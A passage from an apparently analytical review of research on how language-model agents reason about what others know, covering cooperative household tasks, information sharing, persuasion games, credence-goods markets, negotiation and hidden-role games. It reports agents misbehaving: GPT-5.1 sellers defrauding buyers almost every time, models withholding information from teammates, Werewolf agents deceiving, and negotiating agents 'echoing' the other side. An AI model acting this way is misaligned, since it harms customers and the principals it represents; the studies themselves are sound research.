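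In one task, three agents had to put a picture frame on the correct kitchen cabinet. Agent 0 knew that it was cabinet 43 but could not enter the kitchen. Agent 1 knew where the frame was but could not enter that room. Agent 2 could enter both rooms but knew neither fact. Agent 0 began by searching for objects and doing other chores. On turn 5, Agent 1 guessed cabinet 40 and asked Agent 2 to fetch the frame and put it there, which Agent 2 did on turn 10. Agent 0 didn't mention cabinet 43 until turn 16, when it was too late to move the frame.

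Agent 0 had the one fact that mattered and no reason to hide it. It may have assumed that the others knew about the cabinet, realized that they did not but waited too long to tell them, or not considered what they knew at all. A belief probe on turn 4 could have helped distinguish these cases. *EnactToM* includes belief probes, such as what Agent 2 would say about whether a cabinet is open, but only after the task ends, when the agents have already seen one another's messages.

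### How large is the gap between reporting and acting?

*EnactToM* reports main scores of 0% for completing the hard tasks and 45% for the belief probes, but the two scores use different measures. A task counts toward the completion score only if the model's team completes it in all three attempts, while the belief-probe score is an average over single attempts. Averaged over single attempts, the models completed about 5% of the hard tasks. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, a team would succeed three times in a row on about one task in 8,000, so the 0% score adds little to the 5% average. When success in all three attempts is required, the belief-probe score falls from 45% to about 16%.

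There is still a large difference between 5% and 45%. But it appears only in the hard set, as the single-attempt averages show:

| Model | Standard tasks: acting | Standard tasks: reporting | Hard tasks: acting | Hard tasks: reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |
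| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.8% | 5.0% | 5.8% | 44.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 10.8% | 21.7% | 3.3% | 31.7% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 2.5% | 0.0% | 8.3% | 36.7% |
| Average | 18.7% | 19.1% | 5.2% | 45.0% |

On the standard tasks, four of the seven models scored higher on acting than on reporting, one scored the same on both, and the averages are almost equal. For Kimi and DeepSeek the difference is only a few attempts, and some of their attempts are missing and count as failures. The two Gemini models, however, completed tasks considerably more often than they passed the probes. These results therefore do not support the general claim that models can say what their partners know but cannot use it.

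Each set officially contains 150 tasks, but the reported percentages match a set of only 40. The overall scores for success in three attempts are all multiples of 2.5%, which is one task in 40, and the separate scores for cooperative and mixed-motive tasks match totals of 22 and 18. With so few tasks, the result on a single task noticeably changes the score.

The way Juneja and colleagues produced the hard tasks probably explains part of the gap. A coding agent wrote new tasks after seeing examples from the existing pool. For the hard set, 90% of these examples were tasks that models had failed, compared with 80% for the standard set. A new task normally qualified only if a target model failed it with private notes and completed it when all agents could see all the notes. This procedure selects tasks on which models act badly, regardless of how well they report, so it would tend to create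 a gap even if models were equally good at both.

Selection probably doesn't fully explain the low completion rate. If a model completed half of all tasks at random, whether or not the notes were private, a quarter of the tasks would qualify by luck, but the model would complete about half of those on a second try. The tested models completed only 5%, so dividing the information among the agents probably does make most of these tasks difficult.

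The selection also doesn't easily explain why the reporting scores more than doubled, from 19% on the standard tasks to 45% on the hard ones. The probes in the two sets may differ in difficulty. They also require answers in a fixed vocabulary with the objects in a particular order, so an agent could fail a probe because of its format. Until the probes are comparable, the gap is not a good measure of how much agents know about their partners but don't use.

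### What goes wrong in the house

Juneja and colleagues examined 40 failed attempts and attributed 37 of them to problems with coordinating knowledge. In seven cases, an agent shared a crucial fact only after its partner had acted on a wrong guess. In four, agents used their limited messages on the wrong recipient or on something unimportant. One agent knew which table to use and could write only to Agent 1. It tried to write to Agent 0, but the system blocked the message. It then used a message to tell Agent 1 that a chest needed closing, and tried Agent 0 again. Other agents asked partners to work in rooms the partners could not enter.

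In another eight cases, an agent did something useful but never told the teammate who was supposed to know about it. One agent opened the fridge on turn 3, as the task required, but didn't mention it in its later message about other objects. This lapse in communication cannot by itself have caused the failure, because success depends only on the physical state of the house. The audit therefore probably overstates how many tasks the teams lost through poor reasoning about knowledge.

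A comparison of two sets of tasks suggests that deciding what to tell whom is a large part of the difficulty. Juneja and colleagues normally rejected private notes that explained how to coordinate, for example by telling an agent to pass on a result to a particular partner. When they relaxed this rule, the average completion rate rose from 26.7% to 43.5%. The agents presumably understood their partners no better, but with these notes they had less to work out about what their partners needed to know. The two sets of tasks also differed in other ways, so the difference is only a rough estimate of how much such instructions help.

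Models seem to fail even when a task does not require deep reasoning about beliefs. The most complex tasks require second-order reasoning, because one agent has to know that a second knows that a third knows a fact. But models also did badly on tasks in which an agent only had to learn a fact. For example, Agent 0 could send a message about cabinet 43 without reasoning about what Agent 2 thought Agent 1 believed.

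### Private aims in a shared task

Half of the tasks in *EnactToM* give agents private aims as well as the team's goal. In some of the paper's examples, these aims directly conflict with the team's goal, although Juneja and colleagues write that they do not. In one example, the team had to leave the fridge open, but one agent's private aim was to have it closed. That agent announced that it would close the fridge and then did so.

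Juneja and colleagues regard this as a failure to foresee how teammates would respond, since the teammates could have opened the fridge again. The agent may instead have been following its private instruction as well as it could while being open about it. Under the success measure, its choice is a failure either way. Whether the agent went wrong depends on which goal its operator wanted it to put first, and that can't be learned from a test of theory of mind.

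In another example, an agent said in its first message that it needed the fridge closed, contrary to the team's goal. A teammate replied that it privately had the same aim. Juneja and colleagues count this as revealing an advantage too early, but the agents could not have discovered their shared aim by keeping quiet. A disclosure is an error only if keeping the fact private would have served the agent's aims better, as with a buyer's agent that names its price limit.

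The scores do not show whether private aims make coordination harder. On the hard tasks, four of the seven models did better when agents had private aims and three did worse, but the differences are tiny in absolute terms. Kimi-K2.5, for example, completed about 5 of 54 attempts with private aims and 2 of 66 without them.

These tasks also differ from negotiation because all agents share a task, and none can gain by persuading another to accept a worse price. The tasks test whether an agent can balance two aims and decide what to reveal, but not whether it can exploit a partner that wants its private information or protect itself from one.

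### Seeing a need and meeting it

Agent 0 had to realise that its partners needed the cabinet number, because nobody asked for it. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) removed this difficulty by letting agents ask each other for information. Ten copies of a model each held some of 100 pieces of information and worked on tasks that each needed four pieces. A public directory listed who held each piece, and agents kept a copy of anything they sent, so they lost nothing by sharing. The instructions told all of them to cooperate and maximise the group's total revenue, but an agent's own revenue depended only on the tasks it completed itself, so it gained nothing by helping.

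A simple program completed 204 tasks in 20 rounds by requesting every missing piece, answering every request and submitting every finished task. Yadav and colleagues then ran the models in three versions. In the ordinary version, agents handled both requests and replies. In the second, the system sent all the necessary requests and the agents only had to respond. In the third, the system answered all requests and the agents only had to ask for the right pieces and submit their work.

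| Model | Ordinary version | Automatic requests | Automatic sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

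The figures are percentages of the 204 tasks. With automatic sharing, o3 came close to the maximum, so it could find out what it needed and finish its work. With automatic requests, it completed only 15%, although every request stated exactly what the partner lacked. The curse of knowledge cannot explain this failure, because an agent that receives a request for information has no reason to believe that the sender already has it. Gemini 2.5 Flash, by contrast, usually helped when asked but was bad at requesting information and completing its own tasks.

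Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5 mini withhold information even though they gain nothing by it. They analysed 8,807 private thoughts that agents wrote before acting, and attribute the poor results to deliberate strategic choices rather than misunderstanding. They acknowledge that such thoughts may rationalise a choice instead of determining it.

A general unwillingness to share does not explain o3-mini's results well. In the ordinary version, the model truthfully answered about 95% of requests and completed half of the possible tasks, but it completed only 17% when the system sent the requests automatically. Unwillingness to share should have affected both versions. The automatic requests may have been harder to handle because there were more of them. They also went to every agent that held a piece, so each holder could have left the reply to another. "Withholding"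 may therefore cover several problems, including some that have little to do with attitudes towards other agents.

The general ability of the eight models, all from 2025, barely correlated with their performance in the ordinary version (r = 0.16), with ability measured by a public chatbot ranking. Eight models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. The more reliable finding is that models with similar overall results can fail for different reasons, which a single completion rate would not show.

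The same distinction would help explain Agent 0's silence in the house. If Agent 1 had asked Agent 0 for the correct cabinet and received the number immediately, Agent 0 probably hadn't noticed earlier that anyone needed it. If Agent 0 had ignored the question as well, its beliefs about what the others knew would have been a poor explanation for the silence. An operator whose agents don't share useful facts can easily run this check by having one of them ask.

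## Persuasion, markets and hidden-role games

An agent that shares its partner's goals loses nothing by answering a question truthfully, but when their interests conflict, a truthful answer can cost it money. The agent then has to decide what to reveal and what to believe, and anticipate what the other side will infer if it stays silent.

Suppose the van is worth $6,000, $7,500 or $9,000, depending on its gearbox, and the buyer's agent considers these values equally likely. The seller's agent has a mechanic's report that it can show or withhold but cannot fake. If the van is worth $9,000, it will show the report. A buyer's agent that sees no report can therefore rule out $9,000 and should offer no more than $6,750, the average of the other two values. But then a seller whose van is worth $7,500 also does better by showing the report, so silence means the van is worth $6,000. A buyer's agent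 that draws no conclusion from silence might pay up to $7,500 for that van. The buyer's agent can make this inference only if it knows that the report exists, and the seller's agent can anticipate the inference only if it knows that the buyer's agent knows about the report.

In a game of persuasion, unlike in *EnactToM*'s tasks with private aims, an agent can profit by keeping its partner ignorant.

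### A game of selective disclosure

Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, designed a game that a persuader can win only by revealing some facts and withholding others. (The game is called MindGames but is unrelated to Sileo and Lernould's logic puzzles of that name.) A persuader and a target discuss three proposals, such as three AI policies. Each proposal affects three things, such as the safety of language models, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The persuader knows all nine effects and the target knows five. The persuader cannot lie, and wins if the target chooses the persuader's preferred proposal.

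In one example, the persuader wants proposal A, and the target likes public trust and dislikes fast development. The table gives one set of scores that fits this example. An effect counts as 1 if the target likes it, −1 if the target dislikes it, and 0 if the target doesn't know about it.

| What the target knows | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its five facts at the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
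| Also that A slows development and C speeds it up | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Also that B slows development and raises trust | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

The persuader loses if it says either nothing or everything. To win reliably, it has to know which facts the target lacks and what the target wants.

The target is a program that chooses the best proposal given the information it has. It truthfully answers the persuader's questions about its information and preferences but volunteers nothing. It takes every statement at face value and infers nothing from what the persuader leaves out. The game therefore tests whether a persuader can choose what to reveal, but not whether it can anticipate what a target would infer from omissions.

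Moore and colleagues ran the game in two conditions. In one, the persuader could see the target's knowledge and wishes on the screen and win with a single message. In the other, it had to ask for this information. They compared OpenAI's o1-preview with 124 people, who played about 200 games in each condition. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), the same team compared OpenAI's later model o3 with the same human results, then replaced the programmed target with people.

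| Target | Persuader | Won when told | Won when it had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | People | 22% | 29% |
| Program | o1-preview | 78% | Not reliably above 10% |
| Program | o3 | 65% | 6% |
| People with assigned values | People | 35% | 34% |
| People with assigned values | o3 | 66% | 51% |
| People with their own values | People | 54% | 37% |
| People with their own values | o3 | 94% | 43% |

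Against the program, o3 did no better than chance when it had to ask. The chance rate comes from imagining a persuader that reveals n facts at random, possibly repeating itself. The calculation treats two of the nine facts as necessary, two as fatal and five as irrelevant, so the probability of winning is

(7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ].

The first factor is the probability of avoiding both fatal facts, and the second is the probability of then including both necessary ones. The result is highest, at 7.5%, when n = 6. When o3 had to ask, it revealed an average of 5.3 facts per game, and revealing about that many at random would have won about 7% of games. People asked more questions than o3 (6.1 against 4.7 per game) but revealed only 2.5 facts.

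### Where o3 goes wrong

The two conditions separate finding out about the target program from working out which facts would change its choice. o3 was good at the second task, since it won 65% of games when told everything. When it wasn't told, it could have learned almost as much by first asking the program what it knew and wanted. In the 2025 experiment, the models asked about everything relevant in at most 23% of games, compared with about 40% for people.

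Moore and colleagues interpret this as a difference in kind. They think people use a causal model of the target's mind, in which beliefs and wishes produce choices, while o3 relies on associations between situations and persuasive moves. But they acknowledge that limits on working memory or multi-step planning could produce the same results, as could errors by GPT-4o, which classified the persuader's messages for the program. The set-up may also have made planning harder, because o3 received only the conversation's messages at each turn and may have lost any earlier plan it hadn't written in them.

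The human results also don't fully fit the interpretation. People did no better when they could see the target's knowledge and wishes, so finding these out cannot have been their main difficulty. They probably had more trouble working out which two facts would change the target's choice, which o3 did well.

### Persuading people instead of a program

In the second experiment, human targets were assigned values and earned a bonus for choosing the proposal that best served those values. When persuaders had to ask what the target knew and wanted, o3 won 51% of games and humans won 34%, but with about 40 games each, the difference could be due to chance. o3 asked only 0.4 questions per game. Its lead was statistically significant when persuaders could see the target's knowledge and wishes.

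Moore and colleagues then worked out what the program would have chosen if it had learned the same facts as the human targets. In the one setting where a persuader has to ask what the target thinks, o3's disclosures would have won over the program in only 2% of games. The program responds only to relevant facts, so something else must have persuaded people. This is the main reason Moore and colleagues conclude that models can persuade without planning over mental states. In the same setting, o3 hardly asked people what they thought, and it did no better than chance with the program.

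Part of the explanation is that people are more helpful than the program. They can volunteer what they want, for example by asking which option is best for the environment. They can also do the persuader a favour when they lose nothing by it. In the second experiment, people chose as the program would have in 61% of games. In another 20% they chose differently but did equally well, because the program keeps its first choice in a tie and people don't have to. In the remaining 19% they did better than the program would have. o3 therefore did not win by talking people into choices that were bad for them.

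In the third experiment, targets acted on their own views and could change their minds about what mattered, which gave persuaders more room for rhetoric. In one game, for instance, o3 argued that tight safety controls often hide problems. Its 94% success rate is striking but comes from just 18 games. Moore and colleagues also had to discard more than half of the games in both experiments with human targets, mostly because the target's first choice did not match the values they had been given or had stated beforehand.

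These results are good evidence that o3 can persuade without this kind of planning, but weaker evidence that it cannot plan. When o3 could see the human targets' knowledge and wishes, its disclosures would have persuaded the program in 17% of games, yet it won 65% when it actually faced the program. It evidently had an ability that it did not use with people. The same is true of human persuaders, whose disclosures in the second experiment would almost never have persuaded the program. A sales agent's high closing rate is therefore not evidence that it tracks what customers know.

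### Sellers who know what the buyer needs

A mechanic usually knows better than the customer which repair a car needs. Economists call such services credence goods, because the customer has to take the seller's word. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) simulates such a market with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 in every role.

Four sellers compete for four buyers. Each buyer has a big or a small problem with equal probability, and only the sellers learn which. Solving the problem is worth $10 to the buyer. An expensive treatment costs the seller $6 and solves either problem, while a cheap one costs $2 and solves only the small one. A buyer who stays out of the market gets $1.60. Without any rules, a selfish seller does best by giving everyone the cheap treatment and charging the higher price p. A buyer who foresees this expects

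0.5 × 10 − p = 5 − p,

so with prices in whole dollars, she should buy only if p is $3 or less.

In markets that lasted a single round, sellers instructed to maximise their own profit charged $7 on average for the expensive treatment. Buyers stayed away, and the market collapsed. Sellers with no stated objective set similar prices and lost their customers too. Both types of seller always planned to give the cheap treatment and charge the higher price.

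A second version better tests whether buyers consider sellers' incentives. Buyers could see which treatment they received, so sellers had to charge the matching price. A seller then has an incentive to provide the treatment with the larger profit margin. Sellers without a stated objective charged $4 and $7 on average, for margins of $2 on the cheap treatment and $1 on the expensive one. Every buyer bought, even though a buyer should expect the cheap treatment every time, which makes the offer worth $5 − $4 = $1, less than staying out.

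Profit-maximising sellers charged $5 and $9 on average for the two treatments, so both margins were $3 and sellers gained nothing by choosing the wrong treatment. The offer would be worth $3 on average from an honest seller, but no buyer took it. Refusing was defensible, because a seller who always gave the cheap treatment would leave the buyer with nothing on average, and these sellers did plan widespread fraud. Together, the two results suggest that buyers reacted to the price level and ignored what the margins implied about the sellers' behaviour.

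Experience gave buyers only limited protection against cheating. When the same agents traded for 16 rounds without any rules, prices fell, and from the fourth round on almost all buyers bought from profit-maximising sellers, who still planned to cheat nearly every time. When buyers could recognise individual profit-maximising sellers from round to round, the four buyers together earned $55 on average, less than the $102 they would have earned by staying out of the market. With sellers that had no stated objective, recognition raised buyers' earnings from $103 to $184.

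In an earlier laboratory experiment with nearly the same rules, human sellers also cheated, giving the cheap treatment to 73% of buyers with a big problem. Sellers run by GPT-5.1 did so almost 100% of the time when given no objective, and about 2% of the time when told to care only about fairness. The sellers took advantage of what buyers did not know, and a change of instructions stopped nearly all of them, so their fraud is poor evidence that they misjudged what buyers believed. The buyers' behaviour looks more like a reasoning failure, though Erlei and Meub tested only one model.

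### Bargaining agents that change sides

In some negotiations, an agent stops pursuing its own side's interests. Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025), in *Echoing*, had agents bargain over hotel rooms, cars and supply contracts. They told each agent how much different outcomes were worth to it and instructed it to keep this private. The two sides' interests only partly conflicted, since a customer might gladly pay more for a room with a view.

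Some customer agents began to talk like the seller, which Shekkizhar and colleagues call echoing. In one conversation, a customer's agent started proposing packages as if it worked for the hotel, and the hotel's agent accepted one. Across more than 2,500 conversations, the echoing rate ranged from about 5% to 70% depending on the model. Across the three settings, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash echoed in 64% to 73% of conversations and GPT-5 in 2% to 10%. GPT-4o's rate was 58% in car sales but 17% in supply contracts.

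Extended reasoning reduced echoing only slightly, from 37.7% of conversations to about 33%, whether models used low, medium or high effort. Echoing was not simply a problem of weak models, since Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B had a rate of only 11.5%. Echoing began on average in the eighth turn, which suggests that agents lose track of their role as the conversation grows. Telling the customer's agent that it was not responsible for the hotel's success did not solve the problem.

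When agents had to state their role in a separate field of every message, the rate fell to 9%. The team did not test Gemini 2.5 this way, so this figure covers only OpenAI's models and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. Comparing it with the averages above, which include Gemini 2.5 Flash, therefore overstates the improvement.

An agent that echoes has lost track of whose interests it represents, though it may still be right about what the other side knows. In a log, this can look like other errors. If the buyer's agent suggests adding a $600 warranty to the van, its owner may think that the seller's agent persuaded it, or that it misjudged what she wanted. She could check quickly by asking the agent which party it represents. The completion rate would not reveal the problem. About 93% of all conversations ended in a deal, and Shekkizhar and colleagues looked for echoing only among those.

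### Hidden roles and hidden cards

In Werewolf, a few players secretly belong to a team of werewolves, and the others try to identify them through discussion and voting. *Confident at the moment of action* (Joshi, 2026) summarises results from WOLF, a 2025 test in which language models played this game. Werewolves made deceptive statements on 31% of their turns. When other players judged a statement to be deceptive, they were right 71% to 73% of the time, but only about 52% of all their judgements were correct, so most of the errors were probably lies that they missed.

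Joshi concludes that deception is considerably easier for models to produce than to detect. The figures do not quite establish this, because 31% is how often werewolves tried to deceive, not how often they succeeded. The test also relied on speakers' own reports of whether they had been honest.

Better results in Werewolf do not necessarily come from better use of beliefs. In *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave players a running record of how likely each of the others was to hold each role. Across 200 matched pairs of games, the side opposing the werewolves won 39% of games with the record and 20.5% without it. But players' actions agreed with the record only about 21% of the time. Surprisingly, the werewolves' opponents also benefited more when only the werewolves had the record than when only the opponents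 had it. Gao and colleagues therefore leave open why the record helped.

Joshi's own experiment compares a model's stated beliefs with the truth. He used a variant of chess in which a player wins by capturing the opponent's secretly royal piece. From the fourth turn on, each player can occasionally transfer royal status to another piece without telling the opponent. On every turn, the model chose a move and stated how likely each enemy piece was to be royal. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite captured 62 pieces that it had given at least a 50% chance of being royal, but only one of them was. If its probabilities had been accurate, it would have been right at least 31 times.

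Other models did better but played few such captures. GPT-5 mini was right in 2 of 14 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 4 of 8. The opponent was a simple program that moved its royal status at nearly random times, and no method Joshi tried reliably beat guessing as if every enemy piece were equally likely to be royal. So Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's mistake was claiming knowledge that nobody in its position could have had, rather than missing an inference that a better reasoner would have made.

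This could be a symptom of general overconfidence, since another benchmark ranked Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the worst-calibrated of 15 models. Joshi replies that 99% of its excess error came from the high-confidence captures, whereas a generally overconfident model would have excess error everywhere. But his error measure squares the difference between the stated probability and the truth. A wrong guess made with 90% confidence counts as 0.81 and one made with 10% confidence as 0.01, so almost any overconfident model would show this concentration.

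Poker players have to infer hidden cards from bets, and over many hands they can learn how particular opponents play. In *Readable Minds*, Lin and Hou (2026) had three copies of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet play 100 hands per session. In some sessions, the agents could keep notes between hands. Language models then graded how sophisticated the agents' ideas about their opponents were, from level 0 to level 5. In all ten sessions without notes, the agents stayed at level 0. With notes, many reached level 5 within about 20 hands, writing entries such as "He knows I'm tight so my bluffs will get through", in which the agent describes what an opponent believes about it.

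The contrast may partly reflect the study's design, because the graders worked from the notes and the instructions forbade the other agents to write any. An agent without notes could have had the same idea during a hand without leaving anything to grade. There is better evidence that the notes affected play. Agents with notes followed a standard opening strategy 67% of the time, compared with 79% for those without, and changed their behaviour more after they first described an opponent. But their descriptions were right in only about 55% of 56 cases, which is not reliably better than guessing. All the players were copies of one model, so there may have been few differences to discover. The notes show that Claude Sonnet can write down higher-order beliefs about its opponents, but they are weak evidence that those beliefs were correct.

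### What a number can tell about depth

Researchers have long tried to infer players' beliefs about one another from their moves alone. In the guessing game, which Rosemarie Nagel made famous with an experiment published in 1995, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. Level-k reasoning describes players by how many steps they take:

- A level-0 player picks at random, so a group of them averages about 50.
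- A level-1 player expects an average of 50 and picks two thirds of it, about 33.
- A level-2 player expects the others to pick 33, and picks 22.

A level-k player picks 50 × (2/3)ᵏ, which approaches 0 as k grows. These levels differ from orders of belief. A level-1 player only needs to guess what the others will pick. A level-2 player attributes an expectation to them, which is first-order reasoning. Players need to consider what the others think about one another's expectations only from level 3 onward.

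A choice of 22 is consistent with level-2 reasoning, but a language model can produce it in other ways. It may have learned from its training data which numbers tend to win. If it has seen the averages of earlier rounds fall from 50 to 33, it can also reach 22 by continuing the trend, without reasoning about why the averages fall. A choice of 22 also doesn't show the limit of a player's ability, because someone who can follow the argument all the way to 0 should still pick 22 if she expects everyone else to pick 33.

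New rules make recalled answers less useful, and telling recursion from extrapolation requires a game in which the two lead to different choices.

### A test of recursion against extrapolation

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Reasoning or Statistical Extrapolation?*, a paper from September, describes such a game. Fifty copies of GPT-5 decide separately whether to join a public project. Agent i has a private value θᵢ between 0 and 49 and learns the cost p of joining. If N agents join in total, each of them receives

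θᵢ + βN − p,

and those who stay out receive nothing. The number β measures how much the agents depend on one another.

If all agents reason perfectly and expect the others to do the same, each joins when its value is above a threshold. With β = 0.25 and a cost of 35, the threshold is 30. An agent with exactly that value expects about 19 of the others to have higher values and join. It would be the twentieth, so it would receive 30 + 0.25 × 20 − 35 = 0 and be indifferent between joining and staying out. Earlier rounds do not enter the calculation, so the order of the costs should make no difference. But an agent that only continues past trends should do better when costs rise or fall steadily than when they jump around.

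Liu and colleagues ran six rounds with the same set of costs in different orders. They measured how far the number of participants was from the perfect-reasoning prediction. These are the typical errors, in participants, for β = 0.25:

| Order of the costs | No history | Last three rounds visible |
|---|---|---|
| Rising | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Falling | 9.0 | 2.1 |
| Jumping, "converging" sequence | 15.9 | 7.3 |
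| Jumping, "diverging" sequence | 17.2 | 3.3 |

They conclude that the benefit of history largely disappears when there is no trend, and that GPT-5's behaviour fits extrapolation better than recursion. The table does not support this well. In the diverging sequence, history reduced the error by about 80%, nearly as much as with rising costs. The converging sequence with β = 0.75 supports their conclusion most clearly, since the error fell only from 18.7 to 14.2.

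Agents that cannot see earlier rounds cannot know the order of the costs, so the errors in the column without history should be about the same in every row, but they range from 6.2 to 17.2. Either the results vary a lot from run to run or the sequences differed in more than their order, and both would make the other comparisons hard to interpret.

An agent that uses history may still be reasoning well. The perfect-reasoning prediction does not depend on the past because it assumes that everyone expects everyone else to reason perfectly. An agent that sees far more participants than predicted has good reason to doubt this assumption and should adjust its expectations to what the others do. So a recursive reasoner might also perform differently with different histories.

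### An audit of bluffing scores

Measurement errors can also make models look more strategic than they are. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026) rechecked 1,855 games among seven models and withdrew several conclusions from the paper's first version.

In one of the games, each player receives a secret number from 1 to 6 and announces a number that is at least as high. The opponent can challenge the announcement, gaining 4 points if it was a bluff and losing 2 if it was true. If a fraction q of announcements are bluffs, a challenge gains 4q − 2(1 − q) points on average, which is zero when q is 1/3. In the equilibrium that Pechon-Elkins and Chun calculated, players bluff a third of the time overall, and two thirds of the time when their number is 3 or lower.

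Their first version used the wrong payoffs by mistake and gave the equilibrium bluffing rate for low numbers as 34%. The models appeared to approach this figure over ten rounds. But some models had used up their word limit on hidden reasoning and returned empty answers, which the software recorded as an announcement of 1, which never counts as a bluff. This affected 1,274 of 1,280 moves by Moonshot's Kimi K2. These false records pulled the average down to about 34% in the last two rounds. In their real answers, the models bluffed about 52% of the time, well below the correct equilibrium rate of 67%. In a comparison auction, the software replaced unusable answers with the equilibrium bid, so a model that hardly ever gave a usable answer seemed to bid almost perfectly.

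Even valid moves depended on the wording of the rules. With low numbers, GPT-4o-mini bluffed 8% of the time under the original description and 65% to 67% under two rewordings that left the payoffs unchanged. Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed between 58% and 59%. A fixed tendency to bluff predicted each model's later choices at least as well as any equilibrium model that Pechon-Elkins and Chun tried. Yet someone who used only one of the rewordings would have seen GPT-4o-mini bluff at the equilibrium rate and might have credited it with sophisticated reasoning about its opponent.

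A better experiment would change only what the opponent knows. If a model stops bluffing when told that the opponent has seen its number, but bluffs at the same rate when only the wording of the prompt changes, it probably takes the opponent's knowledge into account. A test of second-order reasoning would have to change only what the opponent thinks the model knows.

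## Experiments that trace a hidden fact into an agent's speech

An experimenter can also change only the secret in a scene. If an agent's words change with the secret, the secret influenced them, whatever the agent says it knows. Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, applied this idea to models that speak as characters in games and simulations. The software usually records the whole scene, including who can hear whom, and passes that record to a language model that plays one character at a time. The model's context therefore contains facts that its character could not know.

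### Two scenes that differ in one fact

In one scene, a character who doesn't understand Spanish overhears two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is in the warehouse. A companion asks the character what the mechanics said. The model can read Spanish, but it should answer as someone who doesn't understand it.

If the character mentions the warehouse, the model may have used the Spanish sentence or just guessed. To tell which, Zhang gave each of 480 scenes a twin that differs only in the hidden object and place. If the mechanics in the twin talk about a glove in the church, a model that guesses "warehouse" will do so equally often in both scenes, but a model that uses the sentence will mention the warehouse in the original and the church in the twin.

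The score for a single reply is

D = I(target) − I(foil).

I(target) is 1 if the reply names the object or the place from its own scene, and I(foil) is 1 if it names the object or the place from the twin. Otherwise they are 0. Net use is the average of D, in percentage points. Here are six invented replies:

| What the mechanics said | Reply | I(target) | I(foil) | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror, warehouse | "Something about a mirror." | 1 | 0 | 1 |
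| Glove, church | "There's a glove in the church." | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Mirror, warehouse | "No idea, it was all in Spanish." | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Glove, church | "No idea, it was all in Spanish." | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mirror, warehouse | "Let's try the warehouse." | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Glove, church | "Let's try the warehouse." | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Half of the replies name something from their own scene and a sixth name something from the twin, so net use is 50 − 17 = 33 percentage points. The subtraction cancels out guesses about the warehouse, but only on average, since we can't tell whether a single "Let's try the warehouse" was a guess. For 773 of 782 replies, Zhang's scoring program agreed with human annotators on whether the reply used the hidden fact.

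### What the characters gave away

Zhang tested 11 open-weight models with up to 40 billion parameters and their reasoning turned off. In one condition, the speech was in a language (Chinese, Japanese or Spanish) missing from the record's list of languages the character speaks. In the other, the speech was in English, but the record flagged it as inaudible to the character. Net use was 67 points in the first condition and 72 in the second, and every model scored above 45 in both. When Zhang replaced the speech with noise, only 0.3% of replies named the target.

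Net use of foreign speech depended on the companion's question. It was 82 points when the companion asked what the people had said, and still 53 when the companion asked only whether the character had caught it and 50 when the companion asked what to do next. Stating the restriction more plainly also lowered net use, to 45 points with a flag that the character did not understand the speech and to 34 with a sentence that the character does not speak the language.

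Zhang then used shorter prompts, each with a single event, to test other reasons a character might not know something. With newly invented characters, net use was 75 points for speech out of earshot, 36 for foreign speech, 61 for an action the character could not see, and 72 for a private message to someone else. Results also varied across these cases within individual models. For example, Mistral-Small-24B almost never used foreign speech but repeated unheard speech and private messages in most replies.

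The hidden fact also affected what characters did. Four of the models played characters who had to choose between two places to search. When Zhang changed the hidden fact so that it pointed to the first place instead of the second, the share of characters choosing the first place rose by 49 to 63 percentage points, depending on why the character could not know the fact.

### Correct answers about what the character heard

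A model might leak because it misreads the record and thinks the character understood the speech. Zhang checked this with a belief probe, which showed the model the same scene and asked whether the character could hear and understand the speech. For foreign speech, ten of the 11 models answered correctly in 87% to 100% of scenes. The other, GLM-4.7-Flash, said every time that the character understood. Net use was 68 points in the scenes where the model answered correctly, compared with 67 overall. Counting only correct answers excludes GLM-4.7-Flash, which leaked less than average, and this is enough to explain the small rise.

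In the shorter prompts, net use was 61 points both overall and for correct answers alone. Misreading therefore explains very little of the leakage, except in Phi-4 and Nemotron-3-Nano, which correctly interpreted the flag for inaudible speech in only 34% and 54% of scenes, respectively.

In one example of such a leak, a volunteer called Mira Sen is out of earshot when Alex says that the glove is in the church. Qwen3.5-9B answered no when asked whether Mira heard this, but when speaking as Mira, it told her companion, "I heard Alex mention the glove is in the church". In the twin scene, it reported a broom in the stairwell just as confidently. The companion had asked what information Mira got about the item, which suggests that she got some. But when Zhang removed Alex's remark from the context and kept the question, the model replied that she had not received the findings yet.

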